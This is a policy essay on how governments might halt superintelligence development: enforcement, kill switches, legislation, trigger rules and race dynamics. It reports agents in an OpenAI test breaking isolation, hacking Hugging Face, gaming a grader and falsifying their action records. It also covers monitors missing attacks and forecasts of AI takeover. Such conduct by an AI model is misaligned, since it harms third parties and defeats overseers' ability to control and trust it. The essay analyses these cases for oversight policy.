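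Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification, so their disagreement with MIRI is partly about order. They expect threats to push states towards inspections, while MIRI wants an agreement first, with threats held in reserve. But MAIM mainly addresses the fear that a rival will become dominant. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to build ASI for economic reasons and lose control of it.

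### A violator with nuclear weapons

The hardest violator to stop would be a country with nuclear weapons, above all the United States or China. Iraq and Iran had none when their nuclear sites were bombed in 1981 and 2025. Conventional weapons can also help deter an attack. In 1994, the US government considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul.

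States have sometimes risked nuclear war to stop a threat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba to keep out Soviet missiles, and the two sides came close to war before reaching a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that governments could accept a similar risk if they thought American AI threatened their survival as independent states. Delaney lists attacks that China might consider, from cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics, though he thinks the most extreme ones are much less likely. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, may have more reason to attack, since they can't hope to catch up.

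Whether leaders would start such a conflict depends largely on how dangerous they think ASI is. Suppose a strike would certainly prevent ASI but had a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war that killed a quarter of humanity. The expected loss would be 5% of humanity. A leader who cared only about minimizing deaths would prefer to strike if the chance of extinction from ASI was above 5%, which many researchers believe it is. But a strike would more likely delay ASI than prevent it, so the leader might have to take the same risk again a year later. The evidence that the rival was close to ASI could also be wrong.

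A war could also start by mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. They add that a country could enter a crisis without knowing that a secret cyberattack had impaired its systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows how states would react to an attack on their AI infrastructure. If a data centre also served the armed forces, its owner might mistake a limited strike on it for the start of a full-scale war.

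Governments can reduce these dangers in advance. Delaney suggests building data centres far from military bases and cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of an invasion. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Bombing a nuclear power would still be dangerous with both measures in place.

Great powers often enforce arms treaties on each other by threatening to leave if the other side cheats. In 2019, for example, the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying Russia was cheating. If MIRI is right, leaving a halt on ASI to start a second project would only add to the danger, and the threat might not deter a government that expected to win the race.

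The case for dismantling chips, or at least for devices that let rivals disable them, is strongest between nuclear powers. If China broke the halt and needed ten years to reach superintelligence, the United States could spend most of that time on negotiation and economic pressure. With only four months, the American president might soon have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting it build superintelligence.

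## How a shutdown would be ordered and carried out

In most countries, a halt would begin with an order that companies and data centres obey. Sanctions and air strikes are for governments that defy the halt. The activities the order must stop depend on which of Barnett and Scher's three stages the halt has reached. Barnett and Scher leave most of the details open, and the table shows one way to fill them in, using the rules in MIRI's draft treaty.

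| Stage | Who might give the order | What stops | What may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute response | A national official with emergency powers | The dangerous model, its copies, and any training or research that uses it | Other models within days, the dangerous one only after an investigation |
| Short-term pause | The US president, alone or together with China's leaders | Frontier training and research, and inference from models that seem dangerous | Small training runs that inspectors approve |
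| Long-term moratorium | The members of a treaty | Training above the treaty's limits, banned research and unmonitored clusters | Frontier development, once researchers have "justified confidence" that it is safe |

Most people could keep using existing AI models at every stage, unless one of those models was the cause of the emergency.

### From alarm to order

*Taking control*, the 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, gives the emergency role to a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling as MIRI's draft treaty. Regulators would constantly monitor frontier development for signs of danger. If the risk passed an agreed threshold, they would alert MAGIC and other officials, who would stop the training run or withdraw the model. Regulators would also hold regular drills to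 measure how long this takes.

Detection may be the weakest part of this chain. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. In an incident that became public in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI now knows what that attack looked like, and the next one may look different.

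After an alarm, someone has to decide whether to order a shutdown. Barnett and Scher list as open questions whether the US president could halt AI development tomorrow, under which laws and through which agency. A committee of governments would probably be too slow in an emergency, so a stop order could work like the draft treaty's 30-day emergency limits on training, with one official acting at once and a larger group confirming or cancelling the decision later.

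The order would go first to the company that runs the model, but that may not be enough. American AI companies use foreign subsidiaries and contractors, and Barnett and Scher ask whether these would make it harder for the US government to shut down development. They also want several independent ways to switch off a data centre. If the developer, the owner of the building and the electricity supplier all received the same order, the shutdown could still go ahead if one of them refused or failed to act.

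Making a shutdown easy to order also makes the switch easier to misuse. A hacker might trigger it, a misaligned AI might use it to turn off other AI systems, or a government could use it against companies it disliked. Requiring two authorities to confirm each order would make misuse harder but would also slow down a shutdown. False alarms are less of a problem when the order stops only training, because developers regularly save their work and can continue from the last saved version. Stopping a model that millions of people use does much more damage.

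### Switching off one site

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who calls a local kill switch "probably technically trivial" and says, "You literally unplug a cable." A company that controls the servers a model runs on can cut their power or their network connection. If the model might copy itself elsewhere, it makes sense to cut the network first.

A model's weights stay in storage after the power is cut, so a company could restart the model as soon as the inspectors left. The inspectors would have to seal or guard the storage for as long as the order lasted, which is harder than checking that the chips stay off.

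Manufacturers could also build chips that stop by themselves. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it did not arrive. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that need a valid "operating license" to run. If the authorities stopped renewing the licences, hidden chips would stop along with the declared ones, so the authorities would not have to find them first.

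The length of each licence determines how much computation chips can still do after a shutdown order. If licences last a week, 10,000 H100s that have just renewed theirs could perform another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the draft treaty's upper limit. With daily licences, they would stay just under the limit. If the chips needed a signal every minute to keep running, withholding it would stop them almost at once, but any break in communications could also shut down the hospitals and banks that relied on them.

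This method will not be ready for an emergency in the next year or two. Millions of chips already in use were not made to work this way, and the think tank says existing versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attackers. Countries would also have to agree to put the feature in all cutting-edge AI chips. Whoever controlled the signal could shut down any business that used those chips, which is a good reason to require the consent of several countries.

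### Why a worldwide shutdown is so much harder

Vermeer told Hall that doing any of this globally would be "almost impossible". Officials can unplug a system only if they know where it is running and have authority over the machines. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot compares a system that has spread beyond its original servers to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. To stop such a system, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time.

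Defenders would need an extremely high success rate to shut down a system with many copies. If the system had 1,000 copies and defenders had a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, they would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. A single surviving copy might be able to spread again.

Stopping frontier training worldwide is easier than shutting down a system that has escaped. A training run does not move around by itself, and the largest ones need data centres that intelligence services can probably find. If the governments hosting those data centres cooperated, a worldwide halt to training could consist of a few hundred technically simple local shutdowns. Vermeer's pessimism applies mainly to cases where a system has escaped or governments refuse to help.

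Papernot also doubts that companies would use a switch even where it was trivial to build, because shutting down a system costs them money and helps their competitors. An order that applied to all of them at once would remove the advantage to competitors, but the financial cost is likely to grow. He expects that as businesses and public services automate more of their work, cutting off computing power will also stop more legitimate activity.

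### If a system has already spread

In 2025, RAND held an exercise about this kind of emergency and published the results in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Groups of ten to sixteen people played the US president's most senior security advisers. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

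The four groups that played this scenario wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Some were incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could have made the real problem worse. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the time they knew the cause. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the groundwork for one. They noted that most people who could analyse a rogue model work for AI companies, so the government would need those companies' help. The games lasted two hours, so they are better evidence of what officials would lack than of how a real crisis would end.

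In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts, choosing options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

| Option | Damage it would do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out a pulse that damages electronics | Loss of electricity, communications and computers over huge areas, and possibly nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield the equipment inside them, and nobody can predict the effect reliably |
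| Shutting down the internet | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control, industry and the armed forces | The internet has no central off button, and existing copies of the AI would keep running |
| Specialised AI programs that remove the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs | Lost computing power for everyone else, and perhaps a second program out of control | The idea is speculative, and a sophisticated AI might defeat them |

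Vermeer roughly estimates that the nuclear option would require about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Even without retaliation, the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with backups or protected machines might recover before people did.

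An internet shutdown has a similar drawback. It could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to work together, but people would have to find and remove those copies without using the internet. Many companies and governments would also have to cooperate, and some would probably hesitate to shut down their own economies based on another country's warning.

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable and that governments should put most of their effort into preventing such an escape. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would do far less harm if officials acted while the system was still in a few known places.

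### Legal powers in late 2026

Even a simple local shutdown needs legal authority, and Colgan and colleagues found that US law is too slow for cutting off an escaped system's power. But the government has other powers that can take a model out of service. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

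So the US government can get a model withdrawn quickly if the company cooperates. But export controls are a clumsy tool for this, and the episode did not stop anyone from training new models.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company sold access to them and earned at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the systems down completely.

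The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- a system interfered with a lawful order to shut it down;
- it hid its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage;
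- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits, system data or visits. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just met the $500 million threshold, but a much larger company might be willing to pay it.

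The bill would be useful in the acute stage, but parts of it are slow. It would give companies 15 days to report an incident, whereas OpenAI gives its own staff 30 minutes to deal with an alert. The bill also sets no test a model must pass before the company restarts it.

The bill would fall well short as the basis for a halt. The secretary could act only after an incident, and incidents during structured testing would not count. People might dispute whether that exclusion covers cases like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation but spread beyond it. The bill's list of required abilities does not mention stopping a training run. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt, even if it was close to ASI. A company also could not shut down copies of a model that others had already downloaded.

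The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Around then, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Paul said Congress needed more facts and asked whether every search engine and drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch. His objection blocked only the fast procedure, and the Senate never voted on the bill itself. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections.

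The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in the same month. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that superintelligences built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Britain can't prevent extinction by switching off only its own systems, but a worldwide halt would consist largely of national shutdowns, and Britain would need the power to stop work at Google DeepMind's London offices.

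Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore take a dangerous model away from European customers, but probably could not use these powers to stop a company from training the next one.

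### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in September 2026 that he thinks a kill switch will not work for long, according to The News International. One of his reasons is persuasion. He predicted that AI would become increasingly good at it and that people might not be ready (Williams, 2025, *If AI attempts to take over world*, CNBC). A system that can talk its operators out of using the switch does not need to disable it. Hinton has also warned that an AI could develop subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), which might give it a motive to resist.

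Chips that need regular permission to run could help a little, because the AI would have to persuade people to keep renewing that permission, rather than just persuade them not to press a button. But people would probably renew it anyway if the system was useful and seemed safe. Isolating the system would also help, although a system that nobody can communicate with has little use.

If Hinton is right, a kill switch protects people only while the system is less capable than those guarding it. Nobody knows when that period will end, and a system that hides its abilities could make it seem longer than it is. This supports MIRI's case for stopping development before ASI exists, when the main resistance would come from companies and other governments. Hinton seems to draw a similar conclusion. ZN.UA's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює*, a Ukrainian report on his remarks, reports that he called for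 slower development of superintelligence and for AI that loves people more than itself. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he and 400 other scientists called for a global body to contain AI.

His objection is much weaker against systems that exist today. Companies and governments have already taken current models out of service, and a kill switch could limit the damage from accidents or misuse. It could also give governments practice in stopping AI systems quickly. The danger is that a few successful shutdowns would convince governments that they could wait until ASI arrived and switch that off too.

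## How much time there is to use the switch

Governments that want to stop AI development before ASI exists have a deadline, but nobody knows its date. Suppose they start today, without an off switch. They have to build one, notice the danger, decide to act and then carry out the stop. If they take these steps one after another, the halt comes in time only if

building time + noticing time + decision time + time to carry out the stop < time left before nobody can stop ASI.

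The deadline for using the switch may come before anyone finishes building ASI. If a weaker system could copy itself to hidden servers, or do most AI research on chips that inspectors had not found, governments might no longer be able to stop what followed. This deadline applies to the first decision to halt. Once a halt is in force, breakout time sets a similar limit.

Suppose the deadline is 36 months away, and that building the switch takes 24 months, noticing the danger takes two and carrying out the halt takes one. If leaders need a year to decide, the halt comes after 39 months, which is three months too late. If they decide in one month, it comes after 28 months, eight months before the deadline.

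Governments can start building the switch before there is any warning. Once it works, they need only the last three steps, which take four months with the fast decision and 15 with the slow one. Having the switch already matters most if the danger becomes visible late. If the first sign appeared six months before the deadline, a government with a working switch and a fast decision would finish two months early, but a government lacking either the switch or the fast decision would miss the deadline.

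### Whether to wait for better evidence

MIRI argues against waiting, partly because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Scher and colleagues set their limits low for this reason. They also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling the model's use would take more invasive checks. MIRI also argues that delay gives chips more time to spread and other countries more time to build their own chip industries.

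MIRI adds that a superintelligent system would hide what it could do and make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it was strong enough to win. If so, the clearest evidence will come from systems that are still bad at hiding, and a government that waits for proof from a stronger system may never get it.

One reason to wait before using the switch is that a false alarm could delay medical advances. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI cures would save half of them, each year of delay would lead to 30 million avoidable deaths, or about 0.4% of humanity. If we count only people alive today, a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to cut it by more than seven. The death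 toll from a halt would probably be lower, since the draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI and developing medical applications. But it would grow each year, so it matters whether governments would lift a halt once they found that the alarm was false.

Evidence about AI also improves with time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or do much to deceive anyone. Using them to study the risks of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. However, he wants to slow progress rather than halt it.

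Amodei's argument is a good reason not to have halted AI development in 2023, but it doesn't include a rule for when to halt. Next year's models will be more informative than this year's, and probably more dangerous. The best time to halt would be just before the danger begins, but nobody can predict when that will be.

### AI systems that do AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research faster. This could bring the deadline for using the switch closer while governments are still deciding.

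Suppose ASI requires four more years of research at the speed of people working without AI. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast in the first year and three times as fast in the second, researchers complete 1.5 years of that work in the first year and the remaining 2.5 years of it in the next ten months. ASI then arrives after 22 months instead of 48. If deciding whether to use the switch takes six months, researchers complete nine months of the work in the meantime during the first year, but 18 months of it during the second.

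Several measurements from 2026 suggest that this process has begun:

- The Claude models write most of Anthropic's code. The share was 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.
- At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, The Next Web reported.
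- The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is an eightfold rise each year, up from just over threefold.
- On a test of whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Writing code is only part of research, so AI writing 90% of the code does not mean it does 90% of the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A month later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Chip shortages may still limit the acceleration. But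 a company already working 1.5 times as fast would need only two years for research that its leaders, or a government relying on last year's trend, expected to take three.

AI is also nearing the limit of what existing tests can measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work alone for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR can measure without new tasks. A government that planned to act when AI could work alone for a month would first need someone to write and check month-long tests.

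Outsiders can't judge the deadline for using the switch from products alone, because companies keep some of their most capable models to themselves. OpenAI, for example, trained a research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents (AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves). The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but only a few employees used it and OpenAI never intended to release it. It was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July.

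### How long three incidents went unnoticed

The attack began in a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They were looking for clues on Hugging Face that would help them fool the program that graded them.

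OpenAI's timeline includes several earlier warnings. On 26 May, agents used a weakness in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw agents using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

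The store crashed on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were connected to the attack, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat had been over for some time and the FBI already knew.

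Most of the delay therefore came from failing to recognise what the alerts meant. OpenAI stopped the test quickly once it took the problem seriously, but stopping the models took longer. It ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, staff shut down another version from the same family, six days after reporting that the whole family had been shut down. A government could easily need longer to find everyone's copies than the ten days one company needed to find all its own.

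The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. Almost a month later, it emailed an address the responsible agency uses for tip-offs from the public.

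Agency staff read the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness four days later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, who could have made a national decision, did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The third incident was much smaller. On 18 July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a form claiming that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The site's records listed the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover this, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according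 to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published an account two days later.

| Incident | Start | Company noticed | Company told those affected | Company's public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 to 20 July (8 to 9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | Apology on 28 September (101 days) |
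| Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |

In its apology, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepted that it should have handled its response better.

Anthropic started looking for similar break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. A search of about 141,000 records from cybersecurity tests found three. The search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth break-in from January, roughly seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

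A major disaster would probably be noticed sooner than these incidents were. They did little damage, and in most cases nobody was looking for them. Hugging Face, which suffered the most serious attack, discovered it within days. But a more capable system might take more care to avoid detection.

### Systems that know they are being watched

A model that suspects someone is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test and planned around how they expected OpenAI to check their work. METR found that they quickly worked out how to generate the correct answers but did not expect these to be enough. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the grader would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently not built that check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

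The agents therefore looked for ways to change the records. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, an agent had run one command and made it look as if it had run another. METR saw only small cases, which were most likely trials of the method. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. A government trying to establish within days what a model had done would face the same problem.

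Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the next warning may be much harder to see. The agents in this incident were trying to fool a grading program and made little effort to hide from people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, agents would be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Those copies could then disable the company's monitoring and recruit later models.

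One reader objected that most routes to taking over the world, such as advanced nanotechnology or control of an industrial base, would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the first step, the secret copies. Those copies would matter for an off switch even if a takeover were years away, because the company could no longer trust its records of which models were running.

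A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In the four break-ins by Claude models, the models were told that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. A model that has learned to treat such situations as tests might do serious damage while assuming that none of it was real.

### What should trigger a halt

Governments could tie a halt to a fixed limit set in advance, such as the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. They could agree that a halt would begin automatically after a particular event, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment. Or they could leave the decision to leaders at the time.

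One way to compare these is by their expected cost. Let p be the chance that development is about to become dangerous. A needless halt costs F and a late one costs M. If a method has a chance f of stopping development needlessly when there is no danger, and a chance m of stopping too late when there is, then

expected cost = (1 − p) × f × F + p × m × M.

The table assumes p is 10% and uses invented error rates. The fixed limit always causes a halt, but might be too high to prevent the danger. Leaders are assumed to stop rarely without good reason, but to act too late half the time. Costs are in units of F.

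| Method | f | m | Cost if M = 2F | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 100F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 100% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Automatic trigger | 20% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Leaders decide | 5% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 5.0 |

Leaving the decision to leaders does the least expected harm if a late halt is only twice as bad as a needless one. The automatic trigger does the least if a late halt is ten times as bad, and the fixed limit does if it is a hundred times as bad. Someone who expects ASI to kill everyone will consider a late halt well over a hundred times as bad as a needless one, and will prefer the fixed limit. Someone who mainly fears accidents that people can repair has good reason to prefer one of the other two. Much of the disagreement about triggers therefore probably comes from disagreement about how bad the worst outcome is.

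The Hugging Face incident is an argument against relying on judgement alone. On 27 June, the staff on call knew that agents were misusing the software store but let the test continue. A rule that stopped any run in which agents got around their network limits would have ended the test that day, two weeks before the attack, or possibly in late May. OpenAI is now developing triggers that depend on how serious the behaviour is, and it plans to decide in advance who may pause a model.

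Automatic triggers have problems too. A trigger that depends on test results will fail if the model recognises the test, and one that covers too many kinds of behaviour will go off constantly. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes both the Philadelphia tip and cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. In both, a model ignored a restriction, but the shortened links would not justify halting AI development worldwide.

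The three methods can work together. A fixed limit on training could apply all the time and protect against dangers that nobody notices. A serious incident could automatically shut down the models involved for a week or two, which would be far less disruptive than a long halt if the alarm proved false. Leaders would then decide whether to extend the shutdown. If they couldn't agree, the models would stay off until the period ended, whereas without an automatic trigger they would keep running.

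### Whether a staged agreement would be ready in time

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to adopt their full treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures that let countries show each other what they are doing and gain some trust. Stricter measures would follow as leaders became more worried. They note that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments can begin now without agreeing to a halt. Amodei's plan also has several steps, though he says they need not happen strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

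Arms control has also usually been slow. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. The Montreal Protocol was much faster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, more than three and a half years after the report.

Recent forecasts leave uncertain whether there is that much time:

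| Source | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | ASI | Two or five years would be no surprise, more than 20 would be |
| Forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | AI can automate AI research | Median dates from 2028 to 2033 |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Agents can run secretly inside an AI company | Around February 2027 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A group of agents might be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 |

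Only MIRI's forecast is about ASI. The events that Cotra and Amodei describe could happen long before ASI, but either could make a halt harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can automate AI research, it might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

Suppose governments spent 2027 building trust and the next two years negotiating, and the treaty took effect in January 2030. Inspectors would reach the largest data centres immediately, but the draft's detailed plan allows another two years to find the smallest clusters. The whole system would be ready in time if AI could automate AI research in 2033, but if it could do so in 2028 and ASI followed a year later, ASI would arrive before the treaty took effect.

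A staged plan therefore fits the later forecasts but not the earlier ones. Governments could improve its chances by starting with the steps that take longest, such as collecting chip sales records, developing secure monitoring devices and deciding who can order a halt, even if other steps would be easier to agree on. None of these three requires anyone to stop training models. A temporary limit on the largest training runs could apply during the years of negotiation. If governments wait for a new scare before each stage, the strictest measures will come last, when AI research may be moving fastest.

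In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". They warned that new AI abilities or methods could weaken it, and several things have changed since then.

Because algorithms have improved, the limit of 10^24 FLOP now allows more capable models than it used to. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run of that size at the end of 2026 achieves about as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP did a year earlier. If they improve tenfold a year, it achieves about as much as a run of 10^25 FLOP did. Negotiators could compensate by lowering the limit.

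The growing role of AI in research is harder to deal with, because the draft's checks on researchers don't cover work done by AI systems. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI development. Whether companies have already passed that point depends on what "substantially" means. Research at Anthropic was less than twice as fast in August, so they probably hadn't passed it then. The trend suggests that they may do so soon.

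In the Hugging Face attack, agents also found unknown flaws in software, took control of the system meant to confine them and falsified some of their own records. Agents could similarly mislead inspectors who rely on a data centre's software or its list of jobs, and the draft hardly addresses this weakness. Physical checks, such as counting chips and measuring their power use, are less vulnerable.

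The treaty would probably still cause a long delay if ASI requires much larger training runs than those so far. It would offer much less protection if existing models, working in large numbers, can discover the remaining methods themselves. Governments that adopted it now would immediately need to control what the strongest models, including unreleased ones, do in large data centres.

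## How rivalry between great powers affects the decision to stop

A government that believes superintelligence is dangerous might still keep building it because it expects a rival to build it anyway. Whether that makes sense depends on how likely extinction is, how bad losing the race would be, and what each side expects the other to do.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to stop, without knowing what the other will do. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state, a mutual stop 0.8, losing the race 0.4 and extinction 0. If at least one state races, everyone dies with probability p. If only one races, it wins unless everyone dies. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − p) to each on average.

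| This state | Its rival | Value to this state | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Races | Stops | 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| Races | Races | 0.7 × (1 − p) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| Stops | Races | 0.4 × (1 − p) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.004 |

At p = 0.1, each state races whatever the other does, because racing gets it 0.9 instead of 0.8 if the rival stops, and 0.63 instead of 0.36 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states end up with 0.63 although each would get 0.8 if both stopped.

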